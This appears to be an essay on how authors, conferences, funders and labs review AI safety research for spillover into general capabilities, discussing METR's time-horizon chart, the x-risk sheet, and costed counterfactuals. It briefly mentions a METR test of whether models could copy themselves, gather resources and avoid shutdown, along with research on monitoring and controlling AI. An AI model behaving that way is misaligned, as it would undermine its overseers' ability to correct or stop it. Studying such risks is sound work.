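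Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the distinction matters. In early 2026, its time horizon was almost 12 hours on all the tasks but just over 7 hours on the private ones, which is 40 per cent lower. Most other models differed by only 5 to 10 per cent. Nearly all of the gap came from a few public machine learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and the previous model, Opus 4.5, never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR found the scores legitimate as far as it could tell, and noted that the model was also good at similar optimization problems. It suspected that a handful of tasks was having a large effect on the result.

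Keeping METR's tasks private protects the accuracy of the chart better than it prevents spillover. If a developer trained on those tasks, its score would rise without much improvement elsewhere. If it instead built thousands of similar tasks, its models might actually get better at long projects, and keeping METR's tasks private wouldn't prevent that. A program can check whether a model has succeeded at METR's tasks, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also requires.

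One critic called METR's measure nearly the worst benchmark for AI companies to optimize, because it rewards acting independently for long periods on work relevant to AI research. A METR employee, giving a personal view, replied that companies already aim for AI that improves AI, while the public doesn't yet believe it is possible. If METR's chart had mainly attracted investment into that goal, the employee would expect companies to ask METR how to make their models more agentic and to publish plans for reaching a 16-hour horizon by a certain date. Another participant, who appeared to work at a leading developer, said the company cared about long tasks for reasons unrelated to METR's benchmark.

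Both replies come from people with a stake in the answer, though the METR employee named signs that an outsider could look for. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, whose author built one of METR's tasks, claims that companies do aim for higher scores on the chart but offers no document that shows it.

METR doesn't publish a leaderboard, and its original chart didn't colour the models by company. Both choices reduce the incentive for companies to compete on its benchmark. The employee also mentioned publishing less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark, but found none of these appealing.

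### Mechanize

In 2025, Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu started Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had been researchers at Epoch. Barnett had already left Epoch, according to Fortune. Mechanize sells what AI developers need to train models for office work. Its announcement promised simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data "that will enable the full automation of the economy". Barnett described the company as a bet that most of AI's value will come from broad automation rather than from a few brilliant systems.

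Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Other critics objected that donors worried about AI risk had paid for the experience the founders were now using to speed up AI. Epoch had raised money in early 2023 to last until September 2025, and one commenter asked whether donors would have given that much if they had known how views inside the organisation would change.

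Defenders answered that the donors had received the reports they paid for, and that the founders had been open about doubting the usual arguments about AI risk. They also questioned whether Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. *Announcing Epoch* had described Epoch's purpose as supporting AI strategy and improving forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect as large as the industrial revolution. Someone could share that aim and also want such AI sooner.

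Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed at Epoch. He wrote that he had started it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He now supported faster development on balance, though he worried about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence. He stressed that these were personal views and that Epoch's staff disagreed with one another. Epoch's account on X shared the announcement and wished the founders luck.

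Transferable skills explain the link between the two organisations better than any single finding does. Benchmarks and training environments for AI agents both need a realistic task and a way to score it automatically, so someone who has learned to build benchmarks can start building training environments right away.

The size of the spillover depends on what these people would have done without Epoch. They might have founded the same company or joined a large AI developer. Sevilla said he had turned down chances to join major AI companies because he thought Epoch's work did more good, so a forecasting organisation can also keep talented people out of capabilities research. Many startups fail, and some commenters doubted that Mechanize would change the pace of AI at all. A reviewer should count staff moves in both directions rather than judge by one well-known departure.

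### Whether forecasts speed up a race

A prediction that powerful AI will arrive soon might make companies and governments hurry to get it first. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

The best evidence for it is about investors. *Measuring is not enough anymore* quotes a January 2026 article by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, a large venture capital firm. They wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was agents' performance on long tasks, and they cited METR's chart. They extended the trend to predict that by 2034 agents could complete a year of an expert's work. *How to game the METR plot* also reports a suspicion, based on anecdotes, that the chart influenced large investments, though its author acknowledges not having been in the boardrooms. Articles like Sequoia's can show how investors justify a decision, but they may have made it for other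 reasons.

*Measuring is not enough anymore* compares the chart with Moore's law, which became a schedule that chip companies felt they had to keep. It quotes Gordon Moore calling the law a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. The analogy is imperfect, as METR's employee pointed out, because chip makers could use Moore's law to plan the next generation of chips, while a time horizon is much harder to plan for.

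The timing of the trend is some evidence against the chart having a large effect on AI progress. METR published its time-horizon chart in March 2025. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein recalled that the first version, from December 2024, already showed horizons doubling every four months among that year's models. He said this rate had predicted later models better than the seven-month rate for the whole period since 2019. If the chart had greatly sped up progress, the doubling time should have shortened after publication. But Rein called fitting such trends to 10 or 15 data points "pretty sketchy", and steady progress may have required growing investment that the chart helped to justify.

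Theory doesn't settle the question either. In one game-theoretic model of an AI race, the danger depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly extra investment raises a competitor's chance of winning. When luck matters more than investment, the race is safe whatever the competitors know. As decisiveness rises, the race is at first most dangerous when capabilities are kept private, and it becomes most dangerous with published capabilities only when it is highly decisive. The model covers what rivals know about each other's capabilities, not public forecasts of when AI will arrive.

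### What the forecasters hope to achieve

According to Rein, METR's main concern is that AI could take over much of AI research and suddenly make progress much faster. One company might then gain enormous power, or its safety checks might stop working before anyone noticed. Rein said METR would love to forecast well but finds it very hard, so much of its work is estimating how capable AI is now.

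These estimates can also serve as triggers for safety measures. *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, by METR's founder Beth Barnes, described an early test of whether a model could be induced to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Developers' safety policies use thresholds of this kind, such as Anthropic's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. These thresholds are only useful if someone can tell when a model has reached them.

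In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argued that publishing what models can do, including the tasks and the test results, significantly reduces risk even if it also attracts investment. He accepted that this would sometimes reveal small improvements in agent design, because testers must get the best performance they can from a model and can't always separate the results from the method.

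Rein's rough threshold for much greater concern is a horizon of 40 hours, about a week of work. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so its chart can't yet give a reliable warning that models have reached that threshold. Measuring longer horizons is expensive because METR must write longer tasks and pay experts to complete them. Rein estimated that timing people on the main task set cost between tens of thousands and low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He became less sure of the threshold after METR's experiment with experienced open-source programmers, who worked about 20 per cent more slowly with AI tools.

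### The sheet answered for time horizons

A reviewer of METR's time-horizon work could answer as follows.

| Item | Answer | How well the question fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview | Warns people before AI speeds up its own development | Well |
| 2. Direct Effects | Not applicable | Well, since measuring a model doesn't make it safer |
| 3. Diffuse Effects | Better test requirements and rules, but possibly more competitive pressure | Very well, if the answer includes the harms |
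| 4. What's at Stake? | A government or company slows down in time | Well, though it depends on their response |
| 5. Result Fragility | Tick | Well |
| 6. Problem Difficulty | Empty | Poorly, because people need the measurement before human-level AI arrives |
| 7. Human Unreliability | Tick | Well |
| 8. Competitive Pressures | Empty | Poorly, because there is no method for developers to drop |
| 9. Overview | Informs the public more than it informs companies | Well, but the claim is hard to test |
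| 10. Red Teaming | Investors and developers use the trend as a goal | Very well |
| 11. General Tasks | Tick | Partly, since METR measures coding and doesn't improve it |
| 12. General Goals | Tick, with an explanation | Partly, for the same reason |
| 13. Correlation With General Aptitude | Not applicable | Poorly |
| 14. Safety via Capabilities | Empty | Poorly, unless "the study of AI" covers all measurement |

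The tick for item 5 is easy to defend, even though METR tests leading models. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method that changed recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35 per cent. METR also recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. This happened because the occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which pushed its 50 per cent point further out. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters even more, and its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

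Item 7 gets a tick because the scale is based on how long people take. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual attempts by its human testers fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the human sample as very small and biased. These errors affect the level of the chart more than its direction, because the contributor who examined METR's tasks found that leaving out tasks whose times were estimated hardly changed the long-run trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time a task takes people is a good guide to its difficulty for AI overall, but less so for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

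Items 11 to 14 work badly here because they are about a skill that the research improves. Software engineering is a standard capabilities task, so item 11 gets a tick, but a new METR measurement does not change any model. If the reviewer leaves all four boxes empty for that reason, the sheet will seem to show no spillover, and investors' reactions will appear only under item 10. The reviewer can add the three missing questions under item 15, which is open-ended.

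| Added question | FrontierMath | Time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Who funds it? | OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems | METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it model access and computing credits |
| Who sees the tasks? | OpenAI saw most of the solutions | METR keeps about 85 per cent private |
| Who acts on the result? | Developers, when they announce new models | Policymakers, safety researchers, investors and possibly developers |

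When reviewers ask about a project's funding, they should ask about contracts as well as gifts. According to Epoch AI's *Support us* page, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has given Epoch about $48 million since June 2022. Someone who looked only at that list of donations could miss OpenAI's commission and conclude that Epoch was independent of AI companies. Reviewers should also ask whether a funder can delay publication or keep its own role secret, as OpenAI could.

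It matters whether a developer has access to the questions, the solutions or both, and whether the people who wrote the tasks knew about that access when they agreed to help.

The last question is the hardest to answer honestly, because researchers tend to name the readers they hope for. METR's time-horizon trend did reach policymakers. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, used the trend, and US Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read the scenario. But an investor can act on a rising curve the same day, while a government usually needs a law or an agreed procedure first. If nobody has committed to do anything when horizons reach 40 hours, any response to the warning depends on goodwill, and the reviewer should give the warning less weight than a threshold that a developer has already tied to specific safeguards.

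## How such reviews are done by authors, conferences, funders and labs

Most completed x-risk sheets are self-assessments that researchers publish in the appendix to their own paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped their guide would also help outsiders assess research, but the form has no section for another reviewer's assessment. Conferences, funders and AI companies have their own review procedures. Some of these can stop a paper or a grant, but few consider whether the research would also advance general capabilities.

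### Papers that include the sheet

At least twelve completed sheets are public. Five are the samples that Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote, and one is in the Autocast paper. The other six belong to papers published between 2022 and 2024.

Three of those six come from researchers who did not help design the form. Daniels-Koch and Freedman filled it in for their work on RLHF, and Fluri and colleagues did so for their consistency tests. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper about aligning AI with human values at every level from the individual to the world, also includes a completed form.

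The remaining three are *Representation Engineering* (2023), which reads and steers concepts such as honesty inside a neural network; *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of attacks that try to make language models behave harmfully; and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which combines a test of dangerous knowledge with a method for removing it, called "unlearning". Hendrycks helped write all three, so he or Mazeika contributed to nine of the twelve sheets. The WMDP sheet, from March 2024, is the latest known, but nobody keeps a register, so there may be later ones.

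No conference is known to have required the sheet. The closest attempt to encourage such analysis was a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS 2022, one of the largest conferences in the field. According to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. Entrants had to engage with existing arguments about such risks or about strategies for reducing them. The announcement doesn't mention the sheet or require an estimate of spillover.

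A prize can pay researchers to think about risk, but it can't stop a harmful project. It may also reward a persuasive story about benefits over an admission of harm. The fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter advertised these awards alongside a forecasting prize, although Zou and colleagues had said it was unclear how forecasting relates to general capabilities. Prize money can attract attention and talent to a field, so prize organisers could usefully review the fields they promote.

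### How candid the answers are

Authors describe how their own work could do harm under Item 10, so it is a good place to look for candour. Among the five samples and the sheets for Autocast, *HarmBench*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman's paper and Fluri and colleagues' paper, only the sheet for the theoretical paper on power-seeking has "N/A" there. Authors usually write something, but the quality varies a lot.

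Fluri and colleagues answered that future attempts to pass their tests might improve AI capabilities, that this applies to all evaluation research, and that their paper was not especially likely to have this effect. This may all be true, but the same answer would fit any benchmark, so a reviewer learns little from it.

The *HarmBench* answer is much more useful because it describes a mechanism. Software that automatically searches for a model's weaknesses could make AI systems more reliable, which would give companies stronger economic reasons to let them act on their own. For example, developers could use the software on ordinary tasks instead of safety defences, and a later reviewer can check whether anyone has done this. The answer under item 9 adds that the safety benefit "currently" outweighs the possible gain in capabilities. That judgement applied to early 2024 and needs to be reassessed.

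The answers to item 10 in *HarmBench*, the five samples, and the two independent RLHF and consistency sheets give no estimate of the size of the harm. An author can therefore satisfy the item by naming a possible harm and calling it unlikely.

Some answers to item 9, on why safety gains more than capabilities do, give incomplete reasons. *Representation Engineering* argues in its sheet that its method brings no broad gain in capabilities because it only nudges the behaviour of a fixed model. But a fixed model can still become more useful. Chai and colleagues improved a model's forecasting without any training, by changing how it managed its memory. Steering a model's internal activity might likewise bring out abilities that it has but rarely uses. Running general benchmarks with and without the steering would test this.

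*WMDP* argues that unlearning removes specific capabilities and does not add general ones. This is convincing for the method, but it doesn't cover the paper's other main contribution, a test. A complete argument would consider what developers might do with both the method and the test.

*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* gives a weaker answer. It accepts that people could use the framework to direct AI towards bad ends more comprehensively, but argues that hostile states already understand how to do this, so mainly well-meaning countries and organisations would learn from it. It gives no evidence for this claim about what would happen without the paper. The argument also concerns misuse of AI, which is a different problem from research making AI more capable.

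Daniels-Koch and Freedman wrote the most candid sheet of the six. They replaced the tick boxes with written answers, which let them describe partial effects. Under item 10, they accepted that better reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences in RLHF, had already improved language models a great deal, and that more progress could hasten existential risk. They added that such models might reduce the expertise needed to train AI, letting more people use it for antisocial purposes. Under item 12, they listed helpfulness, research and sequential decision-making among the abilities their work might improve.

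They still expected improvements in reward modelling to reduce existential risk on balance, but said they were uncertain and referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing argument. They also pointed out that the details of their problem were unlikely to change the mind of anyone with strong views about reward modelling as a whole. This is a good reason to review the research line once, thoroughly, and have each paper explain only what it changes. If each paper is reviewed separately, every one can truthfully call its own contribution small.

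Authors rarely tick the boxes for capabilities spillover, where a tick counts against their own work. Zou and colleagues ticked item 12 for Autocast, and Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked item 13 for outlier exposure. Fluri and colleagues left all four boxes empty.

### Whether a sheet has changed a project

The only sign of this is a sentence under item 9 of Fluri and colleagues' sheet: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." Readers can't see what they removed, or whether the sheet prompted them to do it, since they may well have been careful already.

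They also had to decide what counted as a capabilities idea. Their appendix still describes two ways of prompting a language model to forecast more consistently. In one, the model first works out the opposite of the question and makes sure its probabilities for the two add up to 1. Another reviewer might have cut the passage, although its effect on AI in general must be tiny and the researchers did not claim to have found the best prompts. Authors who remove ideas for safety could privately show the list to a trusted outsider, who could confirm that the removals were real and that nothing similar remained.

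Published papers can't show how often filling in the sheet leads a team to abandon a project, because an abandoned project has no paper to attach the sheet to. The absence of such cases is therefore weak evidence that the sheet has no effect. Funders could collect better evidence by asking applicants whether a review had led them to drop or redesign anything.

### The limits of self-assessment

Even authors with nothing to gain from a favorable answer would miss some spillover. They know what they intended and tested, but the people who reuse a method often work in another field, as when researchers applied adversarial training to language models. An expert in that field is more likely to see how the method could be reused.

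The first part of Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper lists principles that engineers use to make dangerous systems safer. One of them, separation of duties, means that nobody can control or misuse a system alone, and it is a good argument against relying on authors to review their own work. The x-risk sheet lacks this separation because the same people do the research, describe its dangers and judge whether the dangers matter. Two other principles, redundancy and defence in depth, also favour adding a second, independent check.

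*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks and Mazeika also helped to write, sets a stricter standard than the sheet. It argues that researchers need to measure both safety and capabilities to establish that a safety method reduces overall risk. The sheet accepts a written argument instead of a measurement. That made sense for a general form, because a theorem can't be tested on a benchmark, but a reviewer can fairly ask for both measurements in an experimental paper.

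Nobody appears to have tested whether two people filling in the sheet for the same paper would agree. The test would be simple, but the result would need careful reading because most boxes are empty. Suppose two reviewers assess 25 papers on the four spillover boxes, making 100 boxes in all. Each ticks 15, and 8 of those ticks are on the same boxes. They agree on 86 boxes out of 100, which sounds good. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

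κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.86. The expected agreement, p_e, is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. That makes κ about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Of the 22 boxes that at least one reviewer ticked, both ticked only 8. If a real test gave a result like this, a single reviewer's ticks would depend as much on who the reviewer was as on the paper.

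### What conferences have tried

In 2020, NeurIPS tried self-assessment on a much larger scale by requiring every submission to include a statement of broader impact. Authors had to discuss the work's ethical aspects and its possible good and bad effects on society. They could avoid this by stating that the requirement did not apply to them, as item 10 also allows in practice.

Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns. The conference's chairs later reported that 13 of more than 9,000 submissions had gone to ethics reviewers and that they had rejected four on ethical grounds. The process very rarely blocked publication, and it could not stop the research, which was already finished.

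*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 of the statements and found that authors differed in how specific and certain they were, and that their concerns included bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Most of these harms come from people using a system. Spillover into general capabilities happens through later research, so an author thinking only about users can easily overlook it.

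In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, on which authors answer yes, no or not applicable and can give reasons. The checklist covers harmful effects on society. Under later versions of its guidance, authors should mention a direct path to a harmful use, such as using a better image generator to make fake videos. They need not mention that a general method for training neural networks could help people build such generators faster. This limit is sensible for a conference that wants to avoid thousands of speculative paragraphs, but it excludes the effect that items 11 to 14 cover.

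Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, studied 231 impact statements from 2021 together with the public ethics reviews. They looked at whether authors presented themselves as able to prevent harm or assigned that responsibility to others. Similarly, authors can describe a danger in an x-risk sheet without naming anyone who will act on it.

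ICML, another leading conference, made the task even easier. Its 2024 instructions included an impact statement that authors could copy if they saw nothing worth highlighting. The statement begins with the paper's goal, which is to advance machine learning. For someone worried about general capabilities, that goal is a reason to look more closely, but authors who copy the statement give it as grounds for saying no more.

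In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, universities and charities, advised research leaders to consider a project's later consequences early on and to praise researchers who identify possible harms. It also suggested that conferences set up a separate review for riskier papers. The advice is voluntary, so it can't stop a project, but it is right that the main weakness of conference review is timing, because by submission a team has spent its money and needs the publication.

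### What funders can require

A funder can raise the question before the work starts, when the plan is easy to change. Stanford University tested this with its Ethics and Society Review, which researchers had to complete before receiving grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI. Applicants described the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them, and an interdisciplinary panel responded, sometimes over several rounds.

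*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) covers the first year, when the panel considered 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered questions about the process, 58 per cent said it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These are self-reports, and people who depend on the grants may be polite about the review. Even so, this is better evidence of changed projects than exists for the x-risk sheet. The review was not specifically about spillover into general capabilities, but a panel could add items 9 to 14 to it without changing the procedure.

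In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, together with Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), set a condition close to item 14 when it invited proposals for research on safe learning-enabled systems. The call excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving performance on standard measures, so a plan to make a classifier safer by making it more accurate on ordinary tasks would not qualify.

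The exclusion rules out projects whose safety gains come from capability gains, but it can miss safety work that also advances capabilities. For example, a 2017 proposal for RLHF would probably have passed. To catch these cases, the funder would also need to ask how others might reuse the method, and ask again when the researchers report their results.

### Review inside AI companies

AI companies can examine a result before anyone outside sees it, and their managers can block a paper. The managers usually keep their reasons private, and those reasons may be commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to current and former staff, the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be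 published. The newspaper described this mainly as a way to protect the company's lead over competitors.

A publication rule meant to protect a commercial lead can look the same from outside as one meant to slow dangerous progress, since both keep useful capabilities results unpublished. But a company protecting its lead can withhold a better training method and use it to build its next model, so the method still advances general capabilities, though in fewer hands. Commercial review can also hold back papers that would improve safety but embarrass the company.

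Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress, though it continued to do such research. Conjecture published a policy in 2022 that sorts its projects into secret, private and public ones. The review applies to projects, so staff know before a paper is finished who may learn about an idea.

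| Procedure | Who judges | When | What it can stop | Coverage of spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-risk sheet | The authors | Usually at publication | Nothing, unless the authors act | Direct, in items 9 to 14 |
| NeurIPS statement, 2020 | Authors, then reviewers for flagged papers | At submission | Publication, very rarely | Only if the authors raised it |
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors, then reviewers | At submission | Publication, on ethical grounds | General methods largely exempt |
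| Stanford review | A university panel | Before the grant | Funding | Not specific |
| National Science Foundation call, 2023 | The funder | Before the grant | Funding | Safety gains that come from better performance |
| Company review | Managers and colleagues | Before publication, sometimes earlier | Publication, and the project if managers choose | Mostly unknown to outsiders |

The x-risk sheet has the most relevant questions but the least power over which research gets done. A funder could give those questions more influence by using them to decide whether to award a grant, although it would be judging a plan before there were any results.

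### A procedure for an outside reviewer

1. **Have one of the researchers draft the sheet before the main experiments.** The draft should cover the whole research line and give a written reason for every answer, including every empty box. Researchers are the best people to describe the method, its assumptions and the intended benefit, so their answers to items 1 to 8 deserve the most weight.

2. **Ask someone with no stake in the project to answer items 9 to 14 separately.** This person should see the research plan but not the authors' answers. A good choice is someone who builds general AI systems in a neighbouring field, because they can say what they would reuse. They must also be willing to keep the plan confidential, since a skilled challenger may notice a useful idea that the authors had missed.

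3. **Compare the two sets of answers and keep both.** Averaging them would hide the disagreement. The authors and the challenger should record under item 15 what they disagree about and what result would change either one's mind. If a benchmark or a transfer experiment could settle the point, the team can add it to the plan while there is still time.

4. **Check the finished work against the sheet.** The reviewer should look at the code, data and appendices as well as the main text. Where authors say that they removed something, the challenger can confirm it.

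5. **For a paper that is already out, start with the paper and read the authors' sheet last.** The reviewer can then look through later papers that cite it and note which ones used it to make AI more capable. The designers of H3, for example, drew on research into induction heads. A citation doesn't prove that the earlier work was necessary, but it gives the reviewer a specific case to examine.

6. **Repeat items 9 to 14 when the circumstances change.** A release of code or data, or a new funder with access to the results, is as good a reason as a move to a new kind of model or into a product. Without any of these, once a year is a reasonable minimum, because an answer such as "currently outweighed" depends on how capable other systems are. The person who repeats the review should be someone other than the original challenger, who may be reluctant to revise an earlier judgement.

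## Weighing the answers and deciding what to do

Reviewers may find that a line of research both improves safety and makes AI somewhat more capable. People who accept that finding still disagree about what the researchers should do next.

### Avoiding spillover or accepting it

Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to try not to advance general capabilities at all. They argue that many safety problems can be worked on without doing so, and that one more researcher adds less in a crowded field like general capabilities.

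If capabilities research is so crowded that one more person adds little, then a safety project's accidental contribution to capabilities also adds little. Crowding is a good reason not to do capabilities research for its benefits, but it also weakens the claim that spillover does much harm.

Critics of the rule made their case in the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. In the January 2023 interview, OpenAI's chief executive described capabilities and alignment as "almost the same thing" and said that progress in each had helped the other. One commenter, evidently Christiano since a reply mentions "your early work on human feedback", disagreed with both Altman and the rule. He argued that what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of ability, and that reaching it sooner does not make them safer. But he thought avoiding all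 safety work that improves capabilities would be a bad idea, because researchers would give up realistic approaches, such as robustness and RLHF, in return for small delays.

The main defender of the rule was probably Hendrycks, since the reply lists general capabilities almost exactly as item 12 of the x-risk sheet does. The defender accepted that the goal is to improve safety relative to capabilities, but thought this a poor rule for making decisions, because researchers who are uncertain, face competition and have strong incentives to build better models will tend to find that their own project has a favorable ratio. Telling them to minimize externalities, in the defender's view, gives them something they can measure.

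Christiano replied that ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities are better than one unit of safety with none. He suggested scoring a project as its safety progress minus X times the speed-up it causes, where X is the harm from speeding up AI. He said he had not seen a reasonable rough calculation that supported so much emphasis on externalities.

They also meant different things by capabilities. Christiano counted anything that removes a barrier to using AI. By that definition, research on honesty would have a large side effect on capabilities, because companies hesitate to deploy systems that confidently state falsehoods. The defender counted only abilities that make a model more intelligent, and warned that the wider definition covers too much, since even talking about existential risk could attract investment to AI. Under the narrow definition, whether a line of research advances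 capabilities can change with the evidence. If adversarial training became the best way to raise accuracy on ImageNet, capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move to something else.

The two were closer on deliberate advances. Christiano had more sympathy for a rule against scaling up models to study their dangers sooner. He thought most of the easy discoveries would still be there once others had built the stronger models, so little would be lost by waiting. But if researchers avoid externalities indefinitely, nobody makes those discoveries at all.

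Each position is reasonable for some decisions. A researcher choosing between two equally promising topics should take the one without spillover. A funder with a hundred applications can't check every applicant's optimistic guess, so it makes sense to start from the rule and let applicants argue for exceptions. But once a team has measured a large safety gain and a small externality, rejecting the project because the externality isn't zero would probably do more harm than good.

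### How often safety research needs stronger models

The disagreement depends partly on whether safety researchers need the newest models. An analysis from September 2026 tried to measure this for 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each one and gave it a score from 1 to 4:

1. The work did not depend on access to AI models.
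2. Smaller or older models were enough.
3. Stronger models improved the work, but the central result also held on weaker ones.
4. The central result required a leading model.

It could score 477 of them.

| Group | Score 1 or 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored work | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most-cited quarter, by citations per year | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Work with authors at leading AI companies | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |

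The share with a score of 1 or 2 was 88.0 per cent for 2019 to 2022 and fell to 61.3 per cent in 2023, probably because researchers then had capable chat models to study. It hardly changed through 2025, although models improved greatly. The share that required a leading model fell from 6.5 per cent in 2023 to 1.9 per cent in 2025.

Scores varied more between subfields than between years. All 43 theoretical papers scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5 per cent of the 104 on interpretability. Most work on evaluations (62.5 per cent) scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring AI had the largest share of papers that required a leading model (8.9 per cent), which makes sense because a weak model can't realistically challenge its safeguards.

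The scores are rough. The analysis's author checked ten by hand and agreed on five, though the other five differed by only one level and none of those involved a score of 4. Even with the instructions rewritten to favour high scores, only 5 per cent of a sample scored 4, so the finding that few papers need a leading model seems fairly robust. The analysis leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies and studies that outsiders never attempted because they lacked access.

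These results support Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to wait for other people's models. They don't show that safety research could have done without progress in AI, because an "older" model in 2025 was far better than the best model of 2019. On this evidence, a reviewer can expect an unusually good reason from interpretability researchers who say they must build a stronger model. Researchers testing safeguards have a better case for using a stronger model, but not for building one.

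### Putting numbers on the counterfactual

Christiano's proposed score needs a counterfactual baseline. A simple version of the score is

Net benefit = s − f × d × m

Here s is how much the project reduces existential risk, in percentage points. The delay d is how many months later somebody else would have published the method. The fraction f is the share of AI progress that comes from the method's subfield, so f × d is how many months sooner advanced AI arrives. The risk added by each month of acceleration is m.

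The numbers in this example are invented. A project cuts risk by 0.010 percentage points. Without the project, its method would appear 3 months later, in a subfield that drives 2 per cent of AI progress, so the project speeds up AI by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 months, or about two days. If each month of acceleration adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, the project adds 0.006 points and is worth doing. If the method would have appeared 6 months later instead, the project adds 0.012 points and does net harm. The added and removed risk are equal at a delay of 5 months.

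| Invented case | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.010 | 0.006 | +0.004 |
| Delay of 6 months instead of 3 | 0.010 | 0.012 | −0.002 |
| Subfield drives 4% of progress instead of 2% | 0.010 | 0.012 | −0.002 |
| Each month adds 0.2 points instead of 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.012 | −0.002 |
| Project cuts risk by half as much | 0.005 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

An error of a factor of two in any one input reverses the answer, and nobody can estimate most of them that well.

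**The harm from AI arriving a month sooner (m)** depends on a person's whole view of AI risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the basic reason to think m is positive, which is that safety progress takes time at each stage of AI development, even if AI systems do most of the alignment work. That argument doesn't establish how large m is. Altman said in the interview that the safest world would be one where advanced AI arrives soon and then develops slowly, so on his view m might even be negative, meaning that an earlier arrival would reduce risk.

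**The cut in risk (s)** has no track record, because nobody has observed an existential catastrophe that research did or did not prevent.

**The share of progress (f)** depends on where a reviewer draws the boundary of a subfield. The example probably overstates the acceleration, because one method is only part of a subfield. It would understate the acceleration if the method removed an obstacle that was holding up everything else.

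**The delay (d)** is the easiest to investigate. Reviewers can look for similar preprints, ask competing teams what they are working on and check how far apart in time earlier independent discoveries were. As in the RLHF dispute, researchers who say that others were close behind should be able to name them.

The example also contains an easy mistake, because it keeps the safety benefit fixed while the delay grows from 3 to 6 months. If another team would have published the same method later, that team would have brought the safety benefit too. The project then contributes only the extra months of protection, so s should grow with d. If the benefit is 0.010 points for 3 months and 0.020 for 6, the project has a net benefit in both cases. The net effect changes sign only when the safety benefit doesn't depend on the delay, for instance because the other team would have developed the method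 for commercial reasons and never applied it to safety. Reviewers should therefore ask who would otherwise have done the work and what they would have used it for.

In a rough model from a related online discussion, the capabilities harm of safety work was only 1 to 10 per cent of its benefit, compared with 60 per cent in the invented example. If that is right, the harm could be at least ten times larger than estimated before it outweighed the benefit. Christiano similarly guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up progress by less than 1 per cent. Over ten years, 1 per cent is 1.2 months, which would add 0.12 percentage points of risk at the rate assumed in the example. Safety work on that scale would hardly be worth doing unless it reduced risk by more than that.

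Conjecture may be right that the harm is larger than it looks, because small accelerations add up. Fifty projects like the invented one would together bring AI forward by 3 months. Their benefits add up too, so counting the projects together changes the verdict only if their safety gains duplicate one another while their accelerations accumulate.

Averages can also hide rare large effects. Christiano thought that people concerned about safety had plausibly accelerated AI mainly through OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which was a deliberate capabilities advance. Looking hard for the occasional project of that kind is more useful to a reviewer than arguing about whether a typical project speeds up AI by one day or two.

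### Safety work that companies would fund anyway

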